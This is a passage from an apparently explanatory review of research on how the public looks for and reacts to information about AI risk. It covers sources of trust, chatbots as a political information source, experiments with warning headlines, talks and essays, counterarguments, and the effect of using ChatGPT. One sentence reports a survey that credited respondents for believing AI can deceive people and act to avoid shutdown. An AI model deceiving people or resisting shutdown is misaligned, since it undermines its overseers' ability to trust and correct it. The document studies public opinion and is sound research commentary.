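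Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) gives a headline figure of 69% who would most trust AI researchers or international bodies. This figure combines university researchers, nonprofit researchers and international bodies, so it does not show that a majority trusts any one of them. Combining them also makes the institute look good, since it is itself a nonprofit. AI companies and their leaders scored much lower.

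Distrust was more common among the people a campaign about AI risk might most want to reach. About 20% of all adults trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, compared with 30% of those very concerned about AI's long-term effects and 35% of those who had never used AI. The survey also asked about "expert-level AI", meaning systems that can work on their own and match skilled human experts at a wide range of tasks. About 57% of adults said that nobody should develop it, or that developers should wait until it was proven safe and controllable. These adults were less likely than others to look for information about AI, and the most likely to trust nobody. People who favoured developing expert-level AI under current conditions were more likely to get their information from AI companies.

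Sources and trust also varied with how much people knew about AI. Bryson Gillette scored respondents on 16 questions about what AI can already do. The top 24% relied most on science communicators and traditional news, and everyone else on social media and traditional news. Science communicators may be better teachers, or people who know more may prefer them. The bottom 15% trusted the executives and engineers of AI companies as much as they trusted university researchers. The scoring is open to question, because it gave respondents credit for believing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Someone who had read many warnings about AI could get that credit without knowing much else about it.

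### Whether worry leads people to look

The German data give a closer look at who searches. Cremaschi and colleagues fitted a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect survey answers that help to predict one another. The answers with arrows leading into a given answer are its parents, and the model writes the probability of any full set of answers X₁ to Xₙ as

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ).

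For example, if an arrow runs from interest in AI to awareness of EU regulation, the model estimates the chance of awareness separately for each level of interest.

Overall, 23% of respondents had heard of the main AI law that the EU was preparing. The estimate was 7% for people with no interest in AI and 40% for those with a very strong interest. It was 20% for people who had not searched for information about AI and 30% for those who had. Yet 90% of all respondents wanted legal requirements for AI. As Downs would expect, many people had an opinion on regulation without having made the effort to learn about it.

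In Germany in 2023, the people most interested in AI, who were also the most likely to read about it, were the least likely to see it mainly as a risk. Of those with a very strong interest, 51% saw AI mainly as an opportunity and 25% mainly as a risk. Of those with no interest, 21% saw it mainly as an opportunity and 66% mainly as a risk. Reading about AI may have made people more hopeful, or hopeful people may enjoy reading about it more.

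Cremaschi and colleagues concluded that information-seeking drives awareness of regulation, but a single survey cannot establish which one leads to the other. To make the network easier to interpret, they also excluded some arrows in advance, including any from people's perceptions of AI to their exposure to information about it. The model therefore could not have shown that fear of uncontrollable AI led people to search for information.

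In real life, worry could lead people to look for information as well as result from what they find. Others might be so worried that they avoid the subject, which would fit the American finding that opponents of expert-level AI were less likely to look for information.

Google searches for "will AI kill us all?" rose in September 2026, and worry may have led people to look for information. But the headlines that may have worried them also contained that phrase, so they may have searched for it just because they had read it. A better test would be a survey experiment that gave people a warning, then recorded how worried they were and which articles they chose to read.

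### Chatbots as a source

Chatbots could change the single voter's calculation by making it easier to learn about politics. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) examined how many people use chatbots this way and what they learn. The team, most of whom worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, surveyed 2,499 British adults in the four days after the July 2024 general election. Television was the most common source of political information, at 54%, followed by social media at 36%, while only 9% named chatbots.

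A second question gave a higher figure. Of the people who used chatbots, 32% had used one before the election to research current affairs or political issues, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a summary for general readers, describes the 13% as the share who sought information "directly relevant to their electoral choice". That is narrower than the paper's result, since current affairs could include events unrelated to the election, such as a foreign earthquake. Both figures are more than two years old, and chatbot use has probably grown since.

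The researchers then tested what chatbot users learn in an experiment with 1,147 people. Participants rated how far they agreed with true and false statements on climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. Each then researched two of the four topics, using either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the statements again. In both groups, research increased belief in the true statements relative to the false ones. The estimated gain was 0.26 in the statistical model's units, and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. The two methods may be equally good, but the experiment does not rule out a moderate difference, because the top of that range is half the size of the gain.

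American studies have found similar results. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, ran two survey experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety, and found that people learned more with ChatGPT than with no outside help, but about as much as with Google. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave California voters either a chatbot or an ordinary digital voter guide before the state's 2024 ballot measures. The chatbot helped people answer detailed questions, and it made gathering information seem like less effort to those who knew least.

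The time saved is too small to overturn Downs's argument. In the British experiment, research took an average of 17.9 minutes with a chatbot and 19.8 minutes with a search engine, or about 10% less. In the earlier example, that would cut the cost of learning from $100 to $90, against a benefit of a tenth of a cent. All three studies also gave people something to look up, so they measured what people learn once they are looking and leave open whether faster research makes anyone start.

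Politics seems to be a small part of what people ask chatbots about. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) analysed 4.3 million conversations from three public collections and found political content in 3.9% of them, using a definition of politics broad enough to include help with a government benefit. Most of the political content was practical, such as requests for information or help drafting a text. The collections contain only conversations that people had agreed to release or had made public, so they are not a random sample of users.

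Zu also compared conversations just before and just after the Associated Press declared Donald Trump the winner of the 2024 election. After the announcement, American users did not bring up politics much more often, but those who did were more opinionated and emotional. If AI incidents have the same effect, users may argue more about AI with chatbots without asking many more questions about it.

A voter could also ask a chatbot whom to vote for instead of learning about the issues. Atkinson and Saproza (2026) simulated this in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* by giving Google's Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 German voters on taxes, immigration and climate change. For a slim majority, it recommended a party closer to their views on those issues than the one they had voted for. The improvement was larger for people with little interest in politics. But Gemini recommended the far-right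 AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard matching formula did, and it hardly ever recommended the left-wing party Die Linke. No voter saw the advice, so the simulation cannot show whether anyone would have followed it.

None of these studies covered AI risk, and the companies that make chatbots have an interest in how chatbots answer questions about it. In the British study, one author worked at Anthropic, whose chatbot Claude was among those tested. Equal learning about immigration or vaccines is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot would inform people equally well about the dangers of AI. Someone who distrusts AI companies but asks ChatGPT whether AI is dangerous still gets the answer from an AI company's product.

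## What happens when people are shown warnings about AI

Few people go looking for information about AI risk, so most come across warnings in a headline, a shared article or a conversation. Researchers have imitated this by showing people a warning and then asking, usually within the hour, how worried they are. Concern rose in most of these experiments, typically by about 6% of the answer scale. Only one experiment questioned participants again later, and part of the rise had faded by then.

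### Headlines about catastrophe

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi, ran the largest test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments, which had 10,800 participants in total. They recruited new participants from Prolific each time: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

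Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read about present harms such as biased decisions and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that all three sets would have the same style.

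Participants then rated AI's "capability" to cause various problems, and in the later experiments also how likely the problems were and how serious they would be. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses before collecting the data. If all 69 were false, three or four would still pass the usual 5% test by luck (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5), so the paper also gives p-values adjusted for the number of tests. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. These are the effects of the catastrophe headlines, compared with no headlines:

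| What people rated | Scale | Month in 2024 | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe | 1–5 | February | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe | 1–5 | June | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe | 1–10 | June | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
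| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–10 | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How serious present harms would be | 1–10 | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How serious present harms would be | 1–10 | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| How likely present harms are | 1–10 | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely present harms are | 1–10 | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |

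An effect of 0.25 on the five-point scale is equivalent to one reader in four moving up one point and the rest not changing. The result held in two separate samples. The effect was weaker on the ten-point scale, where the rise was 0.31, about half as large as a share of the scale.

The capability question is an imperfect measure of concern. People judged how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, and Hoes and Gilardi later worried that the answers mixed likelihood with seriousness. Some readers may have come away thinking AI is more powerful without thinking a catastrophe is more probable.

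The experiments give no consistent sign that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, which some critics fear, but a small effect is still possible. One result in the table could support the critics. In May, people who had read the catastrophe headlines rated present harms as less serious, though the result narrowly missed the 5% significance threshold. The larger June experiment did not reproduce it, and in February the same headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing present harms.

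In all groups, people rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, such as biased decisions and lost jobs, than a catastrophe, and they thought the present harms were more likely. They rated both as about equally serious. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi as saying that people were "much more worried" about present risks, which leaves out the ratings of seriousness.

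### A talk about extinction

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared an audience's answers to an anonymous survey before and after a Harvard event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discussed the argument for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions.

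For the main question, respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose two surveys could be matched, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people gave a higher estimate after the event, six gave a lower one and 54 did not change theirs. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority was already 93% and rose to 96%, while the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

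The study had no control group. One would mainly have shown what happens when people answer the same question twice or spend an evening among others interested in extinction, since few outside events could have changed their minds within the hour. The audience also chose to come. Before Soares spoke, its mean estimate was about twice the 26% that Rethink Priorities estimated for American adults in 2023, though that question did not ask people to assume that companies would be unimpeded. One author was the speaker, who wants the public to take the risk seriously, and the other was the moderator.

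Two features of the survey make the size of the rise uncertain. About 180 people attended, and 40 of them filled in only the first survey. If some of those 40 left early because the talk hadn't convinced them, the matched group was easier to persuade than the audience as a whole. People also chose from seven ranges instead of giving a number, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range to calculate the mean. A move from 59% to 61% therefore counts as a rise of 20 points, and a move from 41% to 59% counts as no change.

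### Articles and essays

Written warnings are useful to researchers because they can give them to people who did not ask for them. In May 2024 American researchers tested mock news articles on a sample matched to the census by age, gender, education, region and race. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. The control group of 1,330 then went straight to the questions, while 877 people first read an article of about 400 words on the harm AI could do to jobs, health care, public safety and education. Another 829 read an article of similar length on AI's benefits in the same areas.

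On a seven-point scale, the warning made readers 0.80 points more pessimistic about AI's effects, while the article on benefits made readers 0.40 points more optimistic. The warning also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points.

A one-sentence warning had much less effect in an earlier American experiment, published in 2021. Among people told that AI could disrupt lives and even end humanity, 55% supported developing it, compared with 58% of those who saw no message.

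The 0.80 probably overstates the effect of an ordinary article, because people had just read claims about most of the things they were then asked to judge. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so it kept the kind of impatient people who were removed from the other groups. The groups were therefore no longer fully comparable, and this may also be why the control group ended up so much larger.

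Another experiment used longer texts about catastrophe. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as "thinking", affects readers' views. In neutral explanatory texts, it made little or no difference. To check that reading could change people's views, the researchers gave another group excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risk, including one that compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Between January and May 2026, 97 Americans from Prolific read this "Doomsday" packet and answered questions before and after.

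These readers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive, and lost some confidence that testing can make AI safe. Hou and colleagues measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which are how many times more probable the data are if views changed than if they did not. The factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether readers changed their views about the chance that humans might lose control of AI, a subject much closer to the packet's own.

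Another reason the evidence on society is stronger than the evidence on testing is that Hou and colleagues asked the same question about society before and after the reading. To avoid repetition, they used different questions each time about testing and loss of control. If the second set invited gloomier answers, views would seem to have changed when they had not. The readers of the neutral texts could have served as a check on this, but the paper tests the Doomsday group only against its own earlier answers.

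The oldest experiment is also the only one with a follow-up. In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander asked some 3,000 of his readers to take part, and he reported the results in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* on Slate Star Codex. Each reader was assigned one of five essays by the last digit of their birth date, which is nearly as good as assigning them at random. Four essays argued that AI could be dangerous, and the fifth, the control, was about whether we live in a computer simulation.

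Overall concern rose by an average of 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, and people who read about AI ended up significantly more concerned than those who read the control essay. No AI essay did significantly better than the others, even though one was, by its author's estimate, only a fifth as long as the rest and several commenters called it dull. This suggests that whether people read an argument matters more than which one they read. The readers were unusual, however, because they already followed a blog that discussed AI risk, and only about 2% had never heard of the debate.

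### Newcomers and experts

In the Harvard audience, newcomers to the subject were the easiest to persuade. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, for a mean rise of 12 points. The mean rise was 10 points among people with moderate knowledge and 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

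Before the talk, people at every level of familiarity gave similar estimates, so a high starting point does not explain why experts' estimates did not change. Experts may already have heard the arguments. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only in the second survey, and people who were impressed by the talk may have decided in hindsight that they had known very little, which would produce some of the same pattern.

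The 2016 experiment only weakly supports the idea. About 1,000 of Alexander's readers had just "a little familiarity" with AI risk, many times more than in the Harvard audience. Their concern rose by 0.8 points, compared with 0.5 for readers in general, but Alexander did not think the difference was large enough to mean much.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested warnings on 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability a person gives to an AI catastrophe.) Each participant read one of four texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings, including one by Stuart Russell, the author of a leading AI textbook, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention catastrophe. Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from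 advanced AI are generally overstated".

After the reading, the experts' answers moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Field suggested that experts hold settled worldviews and may be defensive about them. The sample could also explain the result. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text if the groups were equal, so the study could have detected only a large change. About one in ten of the people Field invited took part, and they may have held firmer views than the rest.

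### Earlier dates and longer descriptions

The experiments provide little evidence that saying the danger is close, or describing it in more detail, makes a warning stronger, though campaigners often try these methods.

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon, of UC Merced, and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment with 2,440 Americans. They told three groups that AI able to replace workers in a wide range of professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. According to the abstract of *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) on UC Merced's website, the three warnings taken together made participants more concerned about unemployment caused by technology, but an earlier date generally did not raise concern more than a later one. None of the warnings changed support for retraining workers, limiting automation or paying everyone a basic income.

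UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), an account for general readers, adds that when the warnings were considered separately, only the 2060 one significantly raised worry about losing jobs. Menon and Zhang thought people may have found the distant date easier to believe, which is plausible, since the 2026 group had to accept that machines would be able to do most jobs within two years. But the 2060 warning may not have worked better than the others, because an effect that just passes the test for significance can be almost the same size as one that just misses it. The article's title overstates the result, since the warnings did raise concern in the experiment.

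In *Study Report*, an article on the website Clearer Thinking, Travis M. tested whether longer descriptions of AI problems raise concern about them. In October 2025, 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 possible problems, from fake videos to superintelligence. Half saw only a one-sentence definition of each problem, and the other half also saw a longer description with examples. The description of superintelligence ended with the possible death of all life on earth. Average concern was 0.14 points higher with the longer descriptions on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

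Travis M. concluded that more information about the dangers does not meaningfully raise concern. The experiment cannot support a claim that broad, because both groups read about 16 dangers and only the amount of detail differed. It also does not rule out an effect as large as the one in the headline experiments. The median person's average rating was 2.63, and a quarter of people averaged 2 or less. If ratings were normally distributed, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 0.18, and the true effect could be as high as 0.32.

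### How the designs compare

The studies used different scales, but dividing each change by the distance between the two ends of its scale makes them roughly comparable.

| What people saw | Who took part | Comparison | Shift towards concern | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five headlines on catastrophe (Hoes and Gilardi, February) | Paid online participants | People who saw no headlines | 0.28 on a 1–5 scale | 7% |
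| Five headlines on catastrophe (Hoes and Gilardi, June) | Paid online participants | People who saw no headlines | 0.31 on a 1–10 scale | 3% |
| A 400-word article on AI's harms | Online panel matched to the census | People who saw only a definition of AI | 0.80 on a 1–7 scale | 13% |
| An essay (Slate Star Codex) | Readers of the blog | Their own earlier answers, and readers of an unrelated essay | 0.5 on a 1–10 scale | 6% |
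| A talk and discussion of about an hour (Kestin and Soares) | People who chose to attend | Their own earlier answers | 6.4 points on a 0–100 scale | 6% |
| Longer descriptions of 16 dangers (Travis M.) | Paid online participants | People who saw short definitions | 0.14 on a 0–4 scale, possibly zero | 3.5% |

On this measure, an hour-long talk by a book's author shifted its Harvard audience's views no more than five headlines shifted those of strangers. This doesn't show that talks are as weak as headlines, because the Harvard audience was already worried and a probability of extinction is harder to shift than a rating of AI's capabilities. The article whose claims most closely matched the questions that followed had the largest effect, so the choice of question may matter as much as the choice of warning.

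The designs also have different weaknesses. Comparing people's answers with their own earlier ones controls for differences between individuals, which helps in a small study, but repeating the questions reminds people of what they said before. Comparing random groups avoids this problem but requires far more people. Paid participants are more like the people a campaign hopes to reach than a lecture audience is. A self-selected audience resembles the real audience of a lecture or book but few other groups.

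### Whether people say what the researcher wants to hear

People who are asked about AI after reading a warning about it can usually guess what the study is for. Some may then give the answer they think the researcher wants. This is called a demand effect, and it can make concern appear to rise when nobody has become more worried. If only one in six of Alexander's readers had raised their answer by three points to be agreeable, and nobody else had changed theirs, the average would have risen by the full 0.5 points.

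A pilot study by the outreach advocate Noah Wilson is especially open to this problem. After reading a three-minute article on superintelligence, 52% of participants became "moderately or much more concerned" about catastrophic risks. The wording suggests that participants rated their own change in concern. Asking people whether an article has affected them encourages them to say yes, and it cannot show how worried they were beforehand.

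Alexander questioned only half his readers before they read an essay, so that the other half would have no earlier answer to move up from. Both halves gave similar answers afterwards. One commenter objected that readers could still tell Alexander wanted to convince them, and might have agreed out of politeness towards a writer they liked. The commenter wondered whether a less popular writer would get the same result. Alexander replied that some readers of the control essay had been puzzled about what it had to do with AI. This shows that not everyone recognised the control, but readers of the other four essays could hardly have missed that theirs were meant to persuade them.

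The Harvard survey is even more vulnerable to people giving the answers they think are wanted, because respondents answered the same questions twice in an hour with the speaker in the room. Kestin and Soares acknowledged that social pressure could have raised the second set of answers, and that anonymity would only partly prevent this. The larger rise among newcomers does not show whether they were persuaded, because people without firm views may be both the easiest to persuade and the most willing to say what is expected.

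Politeness explains some of the other results less well. Participants who wanted to please Menon and Zhang would have had reason to sound most alarmed about the nearest date and to support policies against unemployment, but neither happened. Readers of the Doomsday packet who wanted to help Hou and colleagues would most obviously have reported more fear of losing control of AI, but the clear change was in their general view of AI's effect on society. Participants in the headline experiments had given no earlier answer that they might try to exceed, and they had no author to please. Some demand effect is likely in all these studies, but it would have to be very selective to explain all the results.

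Researchers could test for demand effects by telling some participants what result the study is meant to find. If those participants gave the same answers as the others, demand effects would probably be small. Another test would be to ask the questions about AI some weeks later in an apparently unrelated survey, which would also measure how long the change lasts.

### How long the effect lasts

Alexander asked his readers to come back after a month. By then, concern had lost about 0.2 of the 0.5 points it had gained, and he estimated that about two-thirds of the original effect remained. All four groups that had read about AI were still significantly more concerned than the control group. This is further evidence that politeness doesn't explain the whole effect, because readers have less reason to be polite about an essay they half remember.

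But many people did not come back. By one commenter's count, 3,627 took the first survey and 2,347 the second, a loss of 35%. If the essays bored or annoyed some readers, those readers may have been the likeliest to drop out, and the effect would then seem to last longer than it did. One follow-up also cannot show what happens next. If a third of the effect disappears every month, only

0.5 × (2/3)⁶ ≈ 0.04 points

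are left after six months. The effect could equally have lost its weakest part in the first weeks and then stayed at 0.3 for years.

None of the newer studies reports a follow-up. Hoes and Gilardi repeated their experiment twice but excluded earlier participants each time, which made the three results independent but meant that nobody was surveyed twice. The best evidence on how long the effect of a warning about AI lasts is therefore ten years old and comes from readers of a single blog.

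Even a real effect could be hard to see in national polls. Suppose a warning adds 6 percentage points to the share of its readers who agree that AI could get out of control, a quarter of the public reads it, and a third of the effect fades by the next poll. National agreement then rises by 6 × 0.25 × 2/3, or 1 point, which two polls of 1,000 people could not reliably detect. The flat Reuters/Ipsos figure from 2025 to 2026 is therefore compatible with warnings that make their readers more worried. Those readers may not act on their worry, however, and *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that warnings of extinction are a poor way to build a public movement.

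## When information about AI lowers concern or leaves it unchanged

Most of the warnings researchers tested raised concern, but outside an experiment people seldom hear a warning on its own. They also hear replies to it, read positive news about AI and use chatbots at work. In some studies this other information lowered concern, and in others it had no detectable effect.

### Counterarguments

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls that AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-term future of AI, ran in 2024. About 570 Americans gave the probability that very advanced AI would make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. They then read one argument that AI is dangerous, rated how compelling it was and gave the probability again.

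The first poll listed counterarguments under each argument. Twenty-one people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. If the 28 who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven would occur in about 1 in 80 polls. Many people lowered their estimate even though they called the argument fairly compelling.

When AI Impacts left out the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. In the largest poll, of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them, and the mean rose by about 1.3 percentage points. The evidence for this rise is weaker than the evidence for the earlier fall. Roughly 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them, and a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in 15.

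The reversal suggests that a warning followed by a rebuttal can leave people less worried than no warning. This is tentative because AI Impacts compared separate polls rather than randomly assigning people to see counterarguments or not, and the poll with counterarguments had just 40 participants. One reader of the results proposed adding a reply to each counterargument. If estimates then rose again, people would probably be following whichever side they heard from last. News stories about AI risk often quote a sceptic, so they may resemble the first poll more than the later ones.

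One of the eleven arguments was a dummy that claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. The introduction presented it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. Two real arguments did worse than the dummy at raising estimates, and people found it the third most compelling of the eleven.

The music result implies that much of the change in these polls was noise. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because they could not remember exactly where they had put it. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. If the 500 people were divided evenly among the arguments, about 45 read each one. The margin of error on a 20% share would then be about 12 points, which is too wide to rank the arguments reliably.

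### Expert estimates and anchoring

The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates of extinction risk. This surprised AI Impacts, since people who warn about extinction often cite experts. A commenter pointed out that the argument gave 5% as an example of how likely experts think extinction is. Before reading anything, participants had given a mean estimate of 24% and a median of 11%. A participant who had said 24% therefore learned that experts thought extinction was much less likely.

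The reader's guess was that people moved towards the experts' number. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a figure the person has just seen. A simple version is

new estimate = old estimate + w × (5% − old estimate),

where w is the weight the person gives to the new figure, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). If w is 0.25, someone who starts at 24% drops to about 19%, and someone at 11% drops to 9.5%. Someone who starts at 1% rises to 2%. The same sentence can raise the concern of a relaxed person and lower that of a worried one. Since more than half of the participants probably started above 5%, the average would fall.

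The reader also suspected that people had overstated their first answer, because the world would look very different if a typical person really believed there was a one in nine chance of extinction. If so, people who saw the expert figure may have corrected a careless answer without becoming any less worried.

Anchoring is one possible explanation. Another is that people trust AI researchers, which would give them a good reason to move towards the researchers' estimate. An experiment could separate the two by telling one group that experts say 5%, telling another that experts say 50%, and showing a third a 5% that they know came from a random number generator. Anchoring might move people towards the random number, but trust in experts would not. The expert argument may also have come last by chance, because there were only about 45 readers.

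### Objections people raise themselves

People also think of counterarguments on their own. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a survey that asked a new sample whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which placed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and why. About 31% disagreed. The researchers sorted their reasons by theme, and one answer could contain several themes.

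| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems are more important | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Of the 31% who disagreed, 36% (about 11% of everyone asked) said that other problems mattered more, which was the most common reason. Many of these people rejected the comparison without denying that AI could be dangerous. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad." Others said that AI deserved care but was not on the level of a world crisis, or that climate change would kill people sooner. Younger people who disagreed gave this reason more often than older ones (43% against 28%).

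Rethink Priorities warned that comparing AI with other major threats might provoke a backlash. The survey cannot show that it does, because everyone saw the version with the comparison. Someone who thinks nuclear war is worse may be as worried about AI as before. Researchers could settle this fairly cheaply by showing half of a sample the statement without the comparison, then asking everyone how worried they are.

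The belief that AI is not a threat yet looks easier to change. One person remembered writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that 39 years had passed. Another could not get Siri to take dictation reliably. These were judgements about the AI of 2023, and an event such as the Hugging Face attack gives people a reason to revise them. But many respondents concluded from "not yet" that there was "no need to worry now", without considering how long it might take to prepare. News of more capable AI would not correct that reasoning, though it might make it matter less.

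### Using AI

The clearest fall in concern came when people used AI themselves. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) studied 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts. In July 2023 they randomly chose 504 and encouraged them to use ChatGPT for three tasks, and told the other 537 to do the tasks without it. The tasks were to improve a rude and badly spelt email about a workplace dispute, judge two opposing texts on a universal basic income, and answer questions about a difficult passage. All participants then answered questions about AI.

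| Share who agreed, or thought it likely | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | 38.6% | −10.2 |
| Government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6% | 58.3% | −8.3 |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | 70.5% | +8.8 |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | 56.4% | +7.5 |
| AI or other technology will replace my job within five years | 19.1% | 16.4% | −2.7, possibly zero |

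The margin of error on the first difference is about 6 points, so the true fall plausibly lies between 4 and 16 points. Before collecting the data, Haslberger and colleagues had registered the opposite predictions, that using ChatGPT would make people more negative about AI and more afraid for their jobs. The result is therefore hard to attribute to wishful analysis.

People who had used ChatGPT wanted fewer limits on AI but more state-funded training, support for which rose by 0.21 on a five-point scale. They also placed themselves slightly further to the left politically. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that these users expected to gain from AI and thought the state should help those who would lose. That explanation came after the results, so it still needs to be tested separately.

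The reason the fear fell is less clear. Most of those who used ChatGPT rated it as useful, and people may be reluctant to see a useful tool as a threat. The users may also have noticed its weaknesses. When asked to write about AI and jobs in their own words, they mentioned AI's limitations slightly more than the control group did, and job losses slightly less. A stronger system today could bring the fear back if people relaxed because the ChatGPT of 2023 seemed weak, but it might calm them further if they relaxed because they found ChatGPT useful.

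Neither explanation has much to do with the risk. A person who tidies up an email with ChatGPT learns almost nothing about whether future AI could escape human control. The comparison is also a little unusual, because the control group had to do demanding work while avoiding a tool they had access to. Adding a group that did no tasks would show how much of the gap came from ChatGPT making people more positive and how much from the unaided work making them less positive. About two-thirds of the sample were men and nearly 80% had a degree. Participants answered the questions straight after the tasks, so the effect may not have lasted.

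Surveys of workers show a similar pattern but do not establish its cause. In *What is Work For?* (2026), which covers four countries, people who reported more exposure to AI in their own jobs were less pessimistic about its wider impact. This held in seven of nine major occupation groups. The paper acknowledges that part of the overall association may come from how people use rating scales across similar questions. People who like AI may also seek out work that involves it.

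Contact with AI does not always change people's minds. In one field experiment, researchers recruited more than 1,500 Americans for paid online tasks. An algorithm hired some of them and assigned their work, while a human employer did so for the rest. The researchers surveyed the workers in three waves and found no evidence that being managed by an algorithm affected support for AI in public policy. Unlike the British participants, who used an AI tool themselves, these workers were subject to an AI's decisions.

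Learning that AI can do one's own job is more threatening. FBK-IRVAPP's *What if you see it?*, a 2025 seminar announcement from an Italian research institute, describes an experiment by Massimo Anelli of Bocconi University. Workers in 176 occupations across three countries learn how capable language models are at the most frequent tasks in their field, and the experiment then measures whether they see AI as a threat or an opportunity and which policies they want. The announcement contains no results, but it gives reasons to expect either response. Well-educated workers may understand the risk better than factory workers did with earlier machines, but they also have years of training to protect.

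The closest completed comparison is an earlier experiment in Spain by Gallego and colleagues. According to Haslberger and colleagues, it found that information about the risks of new technology raised support for slowing technological change, but not for compensating those who lose out. Using AI and reading about the risks of new technology therefore moved people in opposite directions on restrictions. The two experiments also differ in country, year and technology, so experience with AI may not explain the whole contrast.

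People can feel better about AI without worrying less about losing their jobs. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average American worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, whether or not they used it at work. In the British experiment, too, people became less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity, but their fear of losing a job barely changed.

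### News of progress

*The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) reports an experiment on how good news about AI affects trust. In March and April 2024, 1,491 people from a nationally representative American panel read short news extracts. One group read about an AI advance in each of language, medicine and dating: the models behind ChatGPT, an algorithm that detects cervical cancer in images, and companion chatbots such as Replika. The other group read about one scientific advance in each of the same fields that did not involve AI.

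People trusted the AI advances less. The gap was smallest in medicine and largest in dating. Of the explanations that Nikolova and Angrisani measured, fear mattered most for language, excitement for medicine, and the perceived benefit to society for dating.

The experiment cannot show whether news of AI progress lowers trust in AI, because it had no group that read nothing and did not measure trust beforehand. For example, if the news raised trust in AI from 40 to 45 out of 100, and trust in the other scientific advances was 60 after the reading, trust in AI would still be 15 points lower. The extracts also described different inventions, so some of the gap in dating may come from how people feel about a chatbot partner rather than AI in general. A person can also distrust a companion chatbot without expecting AI to do much harm.

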